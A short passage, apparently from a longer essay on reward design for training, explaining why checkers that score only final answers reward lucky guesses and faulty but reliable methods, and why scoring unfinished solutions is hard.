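The distinction between decisions and outcomes also still applies. A checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. Averaging over many attempts reduces the credit for guessing, because most guesses fail, but it doesn't help when a faulty method reliably produces the right answer. Scoring unfinished solutions raises the problem of the car and the wall again, because a promising first step has received no reward yet and its value depends on which person or model will finish the solution.
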